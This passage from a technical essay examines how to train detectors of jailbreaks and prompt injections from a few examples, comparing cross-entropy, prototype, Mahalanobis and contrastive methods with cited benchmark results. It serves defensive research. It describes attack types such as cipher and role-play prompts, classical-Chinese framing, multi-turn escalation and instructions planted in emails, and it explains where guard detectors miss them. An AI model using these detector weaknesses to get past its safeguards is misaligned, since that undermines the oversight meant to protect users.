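This happens because the examples nearest the decision boundary come to dominate the gradient. Suppose the detector classifies two texts correctly, with margins of 2 and 6. Its errors *p* − *y* are about 0.12 and 0.0025 in size, so the nearer text has 48 times the influence. If the weights double, the margins become 4 and 12, and the ratio is almost 3,000. However, the gap to the maximum-margin direction shrinks very slowly, typically like 1/log *t*, so halving it requires squaring the number of updates *t*. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent on linear models. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, the optimizer family commonly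 used for language models, changes which boundary training favours.

A large margin is generally a sign that a classifier will work well on new texts. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), only some of the directions that fit the training data generalize well, and theory gives guarantees for those with a large margin. But these guarantees assume that new texts come from the same source as the training texts, and the direction with the widest margin may reflect a surface feature.

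In a made-up example, a detector uses two features: style, from −3 (modern) to 3 (archaic), and intent, from −1 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The training set has one archaic attack at (3, 1) and one harmless modern text at (−3, −1). The maximum-margin boundary gives style three times the weight of intent. A harmless archaic poem at (3, −1) then scores 3 × 3 − 1 = 8, and the detector flags it. The same harmful request in modern language, at (−3, 1), scores −8, and the detector misses it. If the training set also includes the poem, labelled benign, the maximum-margin boundary gives style no weight. A real embedding has hundreds of features, so one harmless example would not be enough.

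Some prompt detectors raise more false alarms when harmless prompts contain more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of injections. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.54%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own detector flagged none, although a detector that rarely flags anything would do the same. These are released guard models rather than detectors trained on eight examples, and training on so few would presumably give even less protection against shortcuts.

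### What the encoder keeps

Fitting new weights to a frozen encoder can work only if the embeddings distinguish the new attack from harmless text. Training the encoder as an ordinary detector may remove such distinctions. The gradient that reaches the embedding is

∂*L*/∂*z* = (*p* − *y*) *w*.

Cross-entropy training moves every malicious text in the same direction, whether the text uses role-play or a cipher. The loss does not reward separating the two techniques, although a later task might depend on the difference.

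Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on the thousand classes of ImageNet with nine different losses and regularization methods. Then they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features for eight other datasets. They also measured how tightly each network grouped images of the same class:

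*R*² = 1 − *d*<sub>within</sub> / *d*<sub>total</sub>,

where *d*<sub>within</sub> is the average distance between images of the same class and *d*<sub>total</sub> the average distance between all images. The distances are cosine distances, and every class counts equally.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation *R*² | Accuracy on car models, using frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|
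| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% |
| Cross-entropy on cosine similarities | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% |

The more tightly a network grouped its original classes, the less useful its features generally were for new ones. The networks had in effect overfitted to the ImageNet classes. Plain cross-entropy had the lowest class separation and the most transferable features, so the experiment doesn't support replacing it. If anything, it gives reason for caution about losses that pull each class together more strongly, as contrastive losses do. An encoder trained only to distinguish malicious from benign text may lose more of the information useful for new classes than one trained on a thousand classes, but Kornblith and colleagues did not test that.

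Tight grouping can also help. The networks with greater class separation did better when the new task reused the ImageNet classes. A detector's old features may therefore work well for a variant of a known attack but poorly for an entirely new type.

### How fine-tuning can distort the encoder

A developer can fine-tune the encoder along with the final weights instead of freezing it. This lets the encoder learn new distinctions, but can damage features that were already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on ten image datasets. On images like the training data, full fine-tuning had 85% accuracy, compared with 83% for training only the final weights. On images from a different distribution, full fine-tuning had 59% accuracy, compared with 66% for training only the final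 weights.

The damage begins with the final weights, which usually start at random values. To reduce the loss, training changes these weights and the encoder at the same time. In a linear encoder, it changes the features only in directions that the training inputs cover. An input pointing in any other direction keeps its old features, but the final weights have been adjusted to the new ones. Kumar and colleagues proved that this raises the error on unfamiliar inputs in two-layer linear networks. Their proof uses squared error rather than cross-entropy, which suggests that the problem comes from full fine-tuning.

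Changing the order of training largely fixes this problem. Kumar and colleagues trained the final weights first, then fine-tuned the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved accuracy by about one point on familiar images and ten on unfamiliar ones, and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. A frozen encoder's advantage also depends on good features and on new data that is very different from the training data. When the new images were close to the training data, full fine-tuning did better than training only the final weights.

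Eight examples cover very few directions, so fine-tuning on them alone could create the mismatch Kumar and colleagues describe. The risk may be smaller for an existing detector, because its final weights are already trained. No experiment on malicious prompts supports either prediction.

### Results that change from run to run

The random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples, can also greatly change the results of fine-tuning the same model on the same data. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT 50 times on a task with about 2,500 sentence pairs. In 48% of the runs, accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing.

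Much of the trouble came from a correction missing from the optimizer, Adam. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. Both start at zero, so they are too small at first and need to be corrected. The version of Adam released with BERT left this correction out. With the usual settings, this makes the tenth update about 6.5 times too large and the hundredth about 3.2 times too large. On a big dataset, the effect fades early in training, but fine-tuning on a small one may end before the effect fades.

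Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that in failed runs the gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers, so most of the network stopped learning. They also tested whether small datasets caused the failures. Many more runs failed when they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and still made three passes over the data, but almost all of these failures disappeared when they made as many updates as on the full dataset. Accuracy was still lower than with all the data, so having few examples limited what the model could learn but did not by itself make training unstable.

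To fix this, they restored Adam's correction and made 20 passes over the data instead of three. On a test of grammatical judgement, the standard deviation of the score over 25 seeds fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points, and the average rose from 45.6 to 62.1. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training longer on 1,000 examples of another task raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5%. *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters* (2021) reports that adding small trainable layers to BERT also avoids vanishing gradients and makes results more stable.

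A new few-shot method can look good simply because its cross-entropy baseline was badly trained. Zhang and colleagues retested several techniques that other researchers had proposed for fine-tuning on small datasets, and the advantage of those techniques shrank considerably once ordinary fine-tuning used better settings.

Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) report results with even fewer examples in *Fight Poison with Poison*. Their task was to tell machine-generated text from human writing, which also means sorting texts into two groups, one of which is meant to pass for the other. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, a relative of BERT, on between 32 and 256 labelled texts. These totals cover both classes, whereas the shots in a *k*-shot problem are counted per class. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on four datasets, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

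| Dataset | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts | 256 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | 86.1 ± 1.0 | 99.4 ± 0.6 | 95.5 ± 6.7 | 98.1 ± 2.8 |
| OUTFOX | 88.2 ± 2.8 | 90.8 ± 1.7 | 87.7 ± 9.6 | 97.6 ± 0.8 |
| RAID | 72.1 ± 4.6 | 69.1 ± 6.6 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 90.6 ± 2.0 |
| SemEval | 82.8 ± 1.9 | 85.8 ± 3.7 | 90.9 ± 2.8 | 93.5 ± 2.0 |

More data usually helped, but not always. On OUTFOX, average accuracy fell by three points between 64 and 128 texts, and the spread increased more than fivefold. There were only three runs, so one bad run could account for both changes. Each seed also selected a different set of training texts, so the spread reflects both the choice of examples and the randomness of training. The choice may matter more here, since Mosbach and colleagues found no instability in the smaller version of BERT, which is closer in size to RoBERTa-Base. Defenders have little control over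 that choice, because they have to train on whichever examples turn up first.

### Forgetting older attacks

A developer could avoid dilution by training on the new examples alone. The gradient then contains nothing about the older attacks, so training can change weights that the detector needs to recognize those attacks. The detector may then get worse at catching them, a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability when it trains on something new.

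Mosbach and colleagues measured forgetting in BERT by testing how well it could still predict missing words after fine-tuning on another task. Its predictions had become worse, especially in runs where fine-tuning failed. Restoring the original weights in about the top 10 of its 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. This suggests the damage was mostly in the upper layers, although a detector might forget attack types differently.

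Forgetting also occurs with training objectives other than cross-entropy. *COPA* (2026) describes a defence that uses reinforcement learning from preferences between answers to train a language model to resist one kind of prompt injection after another. The defence still needed stored examples of earlier attacks mixed into later training to limit forgetting. Developers can do the same for detectors, but adding more old examples dilutes the new ones further.

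### Evidence that cross-entropy can work well

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) present the strongest challenge to the case against cross-entropy in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. They compared a simple cross-entropy baseline with four meta-learning methods, which train on many small simulated few-shot tasks before the real one. For the baseline, they trained an encoder with cross-entropy on classes with plenty of images, then froze it and used cross-entropy again to train new final weights on a few images of each new class.

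In the hardest test, the encoder learned from general images, and each method then had to distinguish five bird species using five examples of each. The baseline was 65.6% accurate. Prototypical networks, which compare each image with the average embedding of each class, reached 62.0%, and the other three methods scored between 51.3% and 57.7%. On another test, randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images raised the baseline's accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, and Chen and colleagues concluded that earlier comparisons had severely underestimated the baseline.

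The baseline sometimes did worse than prototypical networks. With a four-layer encoder trained on other bird species, the baseline got 64.2% and prototypical networks got 76.4%. A variant of the baseline, also trained with cross-entropy but scoring images by cosine similarity, got 79.3%, the best result in that test. A classifier can therefore use both distance and cross-entropy, by turning distances into probabilities and training on those. With deeper encoders, the differences between methods on the bird dataset were much smaller.

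Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, also found that fine-tuning a network trained with cross-entropy was a strong baseline. It beat the best published methods on four standard datasets when the fine-tuning also used the unlabelled test images.

Both studies use images, and their tasks are easier than a defender's in some respects. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the five classes are equally common, and the classifier does not have to keep recognizing the classes it learned earlier. The tests measure accuracy rather than how many attacks a detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. Still, they show that a classifier trained with cross-entropy can learn from five examples per class when the encoder is good and stays frozen.

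Duan and colleagues found similar results for text. Averaged over all four datasets and sizes, plain RoBERTa-Base had an accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 84.8% for CoCo and 74.5% for PECOLA, two contrastive detectors designed for small datasets. RoBERTa-Base and CoCo tied on average F1. With 32 texts, PECOLA's accuracy was close to chance. Duan and colleagues' own method, which combines generated rewrites with a contrastive loss, had the highest average accuracy, at 93.6%, but much of the gain came from the rewrites. With 32 texts from DetectRL, the rewrites alone raised accuracy from 86.1% to 96.9%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 99.5%.

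### Which failures belong to the loss

| Problem | Main cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Few new examples in a large training set | Exact arithmetic, but the harm to prompt detectors is a conjecture |
| Extra weight wears off | Cross-entropy, when the model can fit all the data | Theory for linear models, experiments on images and paraphrases |
| Memorized exceptions | A large model and a shortcut that fits most of the data | Experiments on images, conjecture for prompts |
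| Many boundaries fit | Too few examples | Proof for linear detectors |
| Lost distinctions | An encoder trained for a different task | Experiments on images, where plain cross-entropy did best |
| Distorted features | Full fine-tuning from random final weights | Proof for simple networks, experiments on images |
| Unstable runs | Mostly optimizer settings and too few updates | Experiments on text with 1,000 or more examples |
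| Forgetting | Training on new data without the old | Experiments on BERT, conjecture for attack types |

Cross-entropy directly causes only a small part of the problems listed above. Its gradient shrinks towards zero once the detector is confident about an example, even if the detector has only memorized it. The loss also determines which boundary training favours. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that training drifts towards the maximum-margin boundary for a family of losses that fall off quickly as the margin grows, including cross-entropy, but not for losses that fall off more slowly. A different loss could choose a different boundary from the same eight examples. That boundary might be better, but the examples are not enough to determine which one is right.

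The encoder can supply some of the information that a few examples lack. If it already places new attacks of one type close together and far from harmless text, a simple classifier may need only a few examples. If it doesn't, changing the loss on the final weights won't help much, and the developer has to retrain the encoder or find more data. A frozen encoder with carefully trained final weights is therefore a better baseline for few-shot methods than a brief run of full fine-tuning.

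## Classifying by distance to a few examples

If an encoder already places the new attacks close together, a detector can learn the new type without any gradient descent. It stores the embeddings of the known examples and checks whether each incoming text lies closer to them than to harmless text. The encoder stays frozen, so this method avoids dilution, unstable training runs and damage to the encoder, but its accuracy depends heavily on what the encoder already represents.

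### Nearest neighbours and prototypes

The simplest version is nearest-neighbour classification. The detector embeds every text in the support set once and keeps the vectors. It then gives each incoming text the label of the closest stored vector, or takes a vote among several of the closest. The number of shots limits how many neighbours can usefully vote. If seven vote and the support set contains only three attacks, the detector can never label a text as an attack. Two guardrails for language models, SALLIE and kNNGuard, use nearest-neighbour search on a model's internal activations. As *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) explains, this avoids training even a linear probe.

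Prototype classification represents each class by a single point, the average of its embeddings, called its prototype. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, set out the usual form of the method:

1. Embed every example in the support set with the encoder *f*.
2. Average the embeddings of each class *j* to get its prototype, *c<sub>j</sub>* = (1/|*S<sub>j</sub>*|) Σ *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), where the sum runs over the examples *S<sub>j</sub>* of that class.
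3. Embed the incoming text, *z* = *f*(*x*), and measure its squared distance to each prototype, *d*(*z*, *c<sub>j</sub>*) = ‖*z* − *c<sub>j</sub>*‖².
4. Turn the distances into probabilities with a softmax, *p*(*j* | *x*) = e<sup>−*d*(*z*, *c<sub>j</sub>*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> e<sup>−*d*(*z*, *c<sub>l</sub>*)</sup>, so that closer classes get higher probabilities and the total is 1.

For example, let the embeddings have only two numbers, and let three examples of a new attack type lie at (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2). Their prototype is (0.8, 0.2). The benign prototype is (0.2, 0.8), and the incoming text lies at (0.6, 0.5). Its squared distance is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 from the attack prototype and 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 from the benign one. The probability that it belongs to the new type is

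e<sup>−0.13</sup> / (e<sup>−0.13</sup> + e<sup>−0.25</sup>) = 0.53.

Multiplying all squared distances by ten would raise the probability from 0.53 to 0.77 but leave the text on the same side of the boundary. The scale of a frozen encoder's embeddings is arbitrary, so a probability of 0.53 does not imply that 53% of such texts are attacks.

The average is the natural prototype for squared Euclidean distance, because no other point has a smaller total squared distance to the examples. Snell and colleagues point out that the same is true for a family of distance measures, but not for cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. In their image experiments, Euclidean distance did much better than cosine distance. The choice matters less for text encoders that produce vectors of length one, since the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is twice their cosine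 distance.

### The same kind of boundary, with weights from averages

With squared Euclidean distance, comparing two prototypes amounts to computing a weighted sum. Let *c<sub>a</sub>* be the attack prototype and *c<sub>b</sub>* the benign one, and let the score be how much closer the text is to the attack prototype:

*s* = ‖*z* − *c<sub>b</sub>*‖² − ‖*z* − *c<sub>a</sub>*‖².

Each square contains the term ‖*z*‖², which cancels. What remains is

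*s* = *w*·*z* + *b*, with *w* = 2(*c<sub>a</sub>* − *c<sub>b</sub>*) and *b* = ‖*c<sub>b</sub>*‖² − ‖*c<sub>a</sub>*‖².

In the example above, *w* is (1.2, −1.2) and *b* is 0, so the text at (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.12. The logistic function turns this into 0.53, the same probability as before.

A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy could therefore draw the same boundary. Snell and colleagues suggest that using a linear boundary does little harm, because the encoder can learn the necessary nonlinearity. The two methods differ in how they set the detector's weights. Many boundaries fit eight examples in 768 dimensions, and cross-entropy training arrives at one of them through thousands of small updates. The prototype rule computes its boundary from two averages, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed or on when training stops.

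Adding a class is also easy. If a detector already has prototypes for role-play and cipher attacks, a defender can add classical-Chinese attacks by averaging the embeddings of the new examples and storing the result as one more vector. When another example with embedding *z* arrives, its class's prototype moves from *c* to *c* + (*z* − *c*)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of examples already averaged, and the other prototypes don't change.

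The new prototype can still change how the detector classifies other texts. If the detector adds up the probabilities of all attack types, a text equally far from the benign prototype and a single attack prototype has a 0.5 probability of being malicious. With nine attack prototypes at that distance, the probability is 0.9. Each added prototype raises this probability for every text, so the threshold for flagging a text may have to rise too.

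### Where averages mislead

Harmless text has no single centre, which can be a problem even in two dimensions. In the made-up detector that represents texts by style and intent, an archaic attack is at (3, 1), a harmless modern text at (−3, −1) and a harmless archaic poem at (3, −1). With enough cross-entropy training, the detector would classify all three correctly. But the benign prototype is at (0, −1), halfway between the two harmless texts. The poem's squared distance is 9 from that prototype and only 4 from the attack, so the prototype rule flags the poem even though it is in the support set.

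Several benign prototypes can solve this problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests distance-based detectors on models that accept both text and images. Of the cluster counts it compares, eight benign clusters and one malicious cluster worked best, with an F1 score of 0.922, compared with 0.912 when each dataset had its own cluster. The gain is small, and the researchers left it out of their main results because they had found it using the test data. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) also allows several prototypes per class.

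A defender might instead leave out the attacks and flag anything far from known harmless text. The vision-language paper tests JailDAM, a detector that learns only from benign inputs. In a simple test, 95% of the inputs it flagged were malicious. When the researchers added unfamiliar harmless inputs, such as questions about medical images, that share fell to 57%. Distance from benign examples measures how unusual an input is, so a detector also needs some examples of attacks to tell an unusual question from a malicious one.

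An attack type can also be too varied for one average to represent. If half of the examples use a Caesar cipher and half use ASCII codes, the prototype falls between the two groups, perhaps where there are no attacks. Two prototypes would help, but five examples may be too few to identify the groups. Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't require a type to have a centre, but a single odd example then determines the classification of every text near it.

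Averaging reduces the effect of an odd example, but not by much when the support set is tiny. In the first example, suppose a mislabelled harmless text at (0.2, 0.8) replaces the attack at (0.8, 0.2). The attack prototype moves to (0.6, 0.4). A harmless text at (0.45, 0.6), which used to be well on the benign side, is now closer to the attack prototype, at a squared distance of 0.06, than to the benign one, at 0.10. If the prototype were an average of 30 examples, the same mistake would move it only a tenth as far.

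Even with correct labels, a small support set biases the comparison towards benign. Let *V* be the average squared distance between the texts of one type and their true centre. The squared distance between that centre and a prototype made from *k* random examples is *V*/*k* on average, and this error adds the same average amount to the squared distance between the prototype and any incoming text. If *V* is 0.2, a single example adds 0.2 and five examples add 0.04. A benign prototype averaged over thousands of texts adds almost nothing. In the worked example, an extra 0.2 would raise the distance to the attack prototype from 0.13 to 0.33 and change the verdict to benign. The effect largely cancels out in standard few-shot benchmarks because they give every class the same number of examples. A defender can correct for it by subtracting an estimate of *V*/*k* or by lowering the threshold.

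None of these corrections helps if the encoder represents topic rather than intent. A question about how banks detect illegal gambling money may then lie next to a request for help hiding such money. In the vision-language experiments, classifiers that used general-purpose embeddings from FLAVA, a model of images and text, had an AUC of about 0.6. Detectors that used the internal activations of LLaVA, a vision-language chatbot, reached 0.98 to 0.99, partly because a small network was first trained to separate benign from malicious activations.

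The detector's accuracy also depends on how the encoder was trained. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built the same prototype detector on two versions of OLMo2-7B, an open language model. Average F1 across eight datasets was 80.0 for the version trained only to predict text and 90.2 for the version also trained to follow instructions. Instruction training typically includes learning to refuse harmful requests, which may make the model's activations more sensitive to intent.

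### Allowing for the spread of the data

Euclidean distance treats a difference in every direction as equally important. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where texts normally vary a lot:

*d<sub>M</sub>*(*z*, *c*)² = (*z* − *c*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *c*).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together.

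For example, suppose one feature represents topic, with a variance of 4, and another represents intent, with a variance of 0.04, and the two vary independently. The attack prototype is at (2, 0.5), the benign prototype at (0, 0) and the incoming text at (0.5, 0.5). By Euclidean distance, the text is closer to the benign prototype, with a squared distance of 0.5, compared with 2.25 for the attack prototype. Dividing each feature's squared difference by its variance before adding gives 6.31 for the benign prototype and 0.56 for the attack prototype. The text is now classified as an attack because its intent matches the attack prototype's and the difference in topic is small relative to how much topic normally varies.

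If both classes use the same Σ, the boundary is still linear, with weights proportional to Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*c<sub>a</sub>* − *c<sub>b</sub>*). The main difficulty for few-shot learning is estimating Σ. An embedding with 4,096 numbers, the size used in Llama-3.1-8B, has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from five examples. A defender can estimate the matrix from older data and use the new examples only for the prototype, but this assumes that new attacks vary in much the same directions as old texts. Another safeguard, shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix with one that treats all directions alike, and full shrinkage gives the Euclidean rule again.

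With plenty of data, correcting for spread helps considerably. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested both distances on the last layer of four language models, and Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 by 6 to 10 points. It also beat logistic regression, which trains a linear boundary with cross-entropy, by 1.0 to 2.6 points on three of the models. The two performed about the same on the fourth.

Fomin seemingly found the opposite. In the experiment that left out one dataset at a time, Mahalanobis prototypes labelled 76.0% of texts correctly, 5.8 percentage points less than logistic regression did on the same Llama activations. The results for individual datasets explain much of the disagreement.

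| Missing dataset | Logistic regression | Mahalanobis prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (indirect injections) | 63.1% | 32.0% |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool outputs) | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| All 17 datasets | 81.8% | 76.0% |

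BIPIA and LLMail account for more than the entire gap. On the other 15 datasets combined, the prototypes were about 2.9 points ahead. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested on harmful requests and jailbreaks but used no dataset of indirect injections, so the two papers are largely consistent. Fomin suggests that finding an instruction embedded in a document requires a learned boundary. A planted sentence may change the embedding of a long email only slightly, so a rule that compares whole-text averages can easily miss the change.

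Part of the gap may also come from the threshold. The prototypes raised fewer false alarms than logistic regression on all five purely benign datasets, so they were generally less likely to flag a prompt. Fomin compares the two methods by accuracy, not at equal false-positive rates, and a lower threshold might have caught some of the missed injections.

Neither experiment tests learning from a few examples of a new type, because both estimate the prototypes from thousands of texts. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues repeated theirs with 100 training examples, the average F1 was still between 79 and 86. They take this as evidence that a defender could adapt the detector to new threats with only a few examples. But the 100 examples were a random sample of a broad dataset, so the result shows that the detector needs little data to learn to recognize harmful prompts in general. It doesn't show how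 the detector would learn an unfamiliar technique.

### Five to ten examples of a new attack

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* includes an experiment much closer to the problem a defender faces. The new attacks were conversations that begin with harmless-looking requests and become more harmful over several turns. The researchers added between 0 and 50 of these conversations to the training data, tested on 100 others and repeated each setting five times. The detectors failed to catch the attacks without any examples, but improved greatly with five to ten while remaining reliable on the original datasets.

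The paper tests a Mahalanobis detector and a nearest-neighbour detector. The latter scores a text by

*s* = ‖*z* − *z*<sub>benign</sub>‖ − ‖*z* − *z*<sub>malicious</sub>‖,

where *z*<sub>benign</sub> and *z*<sub>malicious</sub> are its 50th-nearest benign and malicious neighbours. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first protects against outliers. Both detectors work on activations that a small network has compressed from 4,096 numbers to 256. The network's training pulls texts from the same dataset together and pushes the benign and malicious centres apart. In one comparison, the Mahalanobis detector had an accuracy of only 50.6% without this compression, about the same as flagging everything.

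The compression probably also explains much of the fast learning. If there are only ten examples of the new attack, a text's 50th-nearest malicious neighbour can't be one of them. Unless this experiment used a lower number, the new examples could directly affect the nearest-neighbour score only by pushing other neighbours a few places down the list. The improvement would then have to come mostly from retraining the network or resetting the threshold. So this is good evidence that a detector can learn a new type from five to ten examples, but weaker evidence that measuring distances in a frozen encoder is enough.

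The experiment covers only the two distance-based detectors, so it also doesn't show that distance rules learn faster than cross-entropy. Both detectors had many false alarms in the paper's main test on LLaVA. With their chosen thresholds and best layer, the nearest-neighbour detector flagged 10% of benign inputs on average, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged 15%.

### Training the encoder on simulated new attacks

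A developer can also train an encoder specifically for prototype classification. The usual method is episodic training, in which each training step, or episode, imitates the few-shot task. For malicious prompts, an episode might look like this:

1. Choose a few known attack types at random, along with some harmless text, and treat them all as new.
2. Draw five examples of each as a support set, and 15 others as test texts.
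3. Compute the prototypes from the support set, and classify the test texts by distance.
4. Update the encoder to reduce the average cross-entropy loss on the test texts.
5. Discard the prototypes and start again with other types.

A prototypical network uses the same loss as an ordinary classifier, but its class weights come from averages and it trains on many small tasks.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on miniImageNet, a set of small photographs, where each task was to distinguish five unfamiliar classes. With five examples per class, the network was 68.2% accurate, compared with 49.8% for nearest neighbours on the features of an ordinary classifier. With one example per class, the figures were 49.4% and 28.9%. A prototype made from one example is just that example, so averaging can't explain this gain, which must come from the training or the distance measure. Training worked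 better when each episode contained more classes than the final task, and usually when it had the same number of examples per class as that task.

Episodic training depends on having enough old types to learn from. Snell and colleagues had 64 training classes in miniImageNet and 4,800 in a set of handwritten characters, counting rotated copies. But the benchmark by Peng and colleagues contains only six attack strategies, and Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve families of jailbreak. A developer could draw many different episodes from six strategies, but the encoder might learn to recognize those six very well without getting better at learning new ones.

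It also assumes that new types differ from harmless text in ways that mattered for the old ones. If none of the training types depended on literary style, nothing in training makes the encoder preserve it, and prototypes for classical-Chinese attacks may end up among harmless texts. Fomin's results for held-out datasets suggest that a developer can't assume new types will resemble old ones in this way. A fair test would withhold entire types from the episodes, not just individual prompts.

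Matching networks, an earlier method, also use episodes but don't average the examples in each class. Each support example adds weight to its own class, and the weight depends on the example's similarity to the incoming text, usually through a softmax over cosine similarities. With one example per class and the same distance measure, this is equivalent to a prototypical network. With more examples, the number in each class affects the result. Suppose the weights in the first worked example depend on ten times the squared distance, and the only benign example is at (0.2, 0.8). The attack probability is then 0.92, but with three benign examples at that point it is 0.80. A detector with five attacks and thousands of harmless texts would need to correct for this imbalance.

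Relation networks replace the fixed distance with a learned comparison. A second neural network takes the embedding of the incoming text and a combined embedding of one class's examples, and outputs a score for how well they match. In principle, this network could learn that a shared topic matters less than a shared way of framing a request. But it too has to learn from known attack types, so it also needs many varied types, and it adds more parameters to fit.

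MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent should be enough to learn a new task. For each of many simulated tasks, it takes one or more steps on the support set, such as *θ*′ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*<sub>support</sub>(*θ*), where *θ* are the starting weights and *α* is the step size. It then changes *θ* to reduce the loss of the adapted weights *θ*′ on the test texts. This requires second derivatives, which slow down training. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes a first-order version that leaves these out and a related method, Reptile, that updates the starting weights directly from the adapted ones. Unlike adding a prototype, adapting with MAML changes the model's weights, so it could make the detector worse at catching older attacks.

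In the image test by Chen and colleagues, the cross-entropy baseline beat prototypical networks, and both beat matching networks, relation networks and MAML. There appear to be no published tests of episodic training or MAML on jailbreaks or prompt injections, so it is unknown whether any of these methods would help a prompt detector.

The closest evidence comes from network security, where detectors classify traffic records instead of texts. Martinez-Lopez, Santana and Rahouti (2025), in *Learning in Multiple Spaces*, trained intrusion detectors on only 200 records from each of three datasets. On one dataset, a plain prototypical network had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of 84.6%, compared with 72.1% for the best traditional classifier. On the other two, it was 3.3 and 1.3 points behind. Its F1 score was higher than the best traditional classifier's on two of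 the three datasets. Combining several distance measures improved on the plain network's results on all three. But the traditional classifiers were methods such as random forests and logistic regression, so any advantage over them may come from using a neural network and not from prototypes. The researchers present their method as a defence against unknown attacks but describe no test in which they withheld an attack class from training.

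## Training the encoder on pairs of examples

If a frozen encoder places classical-Chinese attacks next to harmless classical poems, a rule based on distance will confuse the two. Contrastive fine-tuning changes the encoder so that texts of the same class move closer together and texts of different classes move further apart. A prototype rule or a simple linear classifier can then label new texts. Episodic training has a similar goal but needs many known attack types, whereas contrastive fine-tuning can start with a few texts in each of two classes, malicious and benign.

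### From 16 texts to 120 pairs

Contrastive training uses pairs of labelled texts as examples, whereas cross-entropy training uses single texts. Since *n* texts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, eight malicious and eight benign texts make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Of these, 56 are same-class pairs (28 malicious and 28 benign), and the other 8 × 8 = 64 are cross-class.

The 120 pairs all come from the same 16 texts, so they are not independent. If all eight attacks ask about explosives, the encoder can satisfy all 28 attack pairs by grouping texts about explosives. One mislabeled text gives the wrong label to all 15 pairs that contain it. A large encoder could also memorize which of the 16 texts belong together, just as a classifier can memorize eight exceptions.

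Training the encoder on pairs sets a stricter requirement than training a linear classifier, because the attacks must lie near each other as well as on the correct side of a boundary. Whether this helps with a ninth attack depends on which shared feature the encoder uses to group the first eight.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced the loss that most later work uses. It takes each text *i* in a training batch in turn as the anchor. The anchor's positives, *P*(*i*), are the other texts in the batch with the same label, and its negatives are the texts with a different label. All embeddings have length one, so the product *z<sub>i</sub>*·*z<sub>a</sub>* is the cosine similarity of two texts. The loss for the anchor is

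*L<sub>i</sub>* = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σ<sub>*p*∈*P*(*i*)</sub> log [e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*·*z<sub>p</sub>*/*τ*</sup> / Σ<sub>*a*≠*i*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*·*z<sub>a</sub>*/*τ*</sup>],

where *τ* is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction in brackets is the positive's share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch, after the exponential has exaggerated the differences. The loss is low when the positives have nearly all of that total.

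For example, suppose the anchor is an attack in classical Chinese, and the batch also contains another attack, a harmless classical poem and a question about cooking. Their similarities to the anchor are 0.6, 0.5 and 0. With a temperature of 0.1, the three exponentials are e<sup>6</sup> = 403, e<sup>5</sup> = 148 and e<sup>0</sup> = 1. The other attack's share of the total is 403/552 = 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31.

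The gradient determines how strongly training moves the anchor relative to each text. Let *q<sub>ia</sub>* be the share of text *a*. Then

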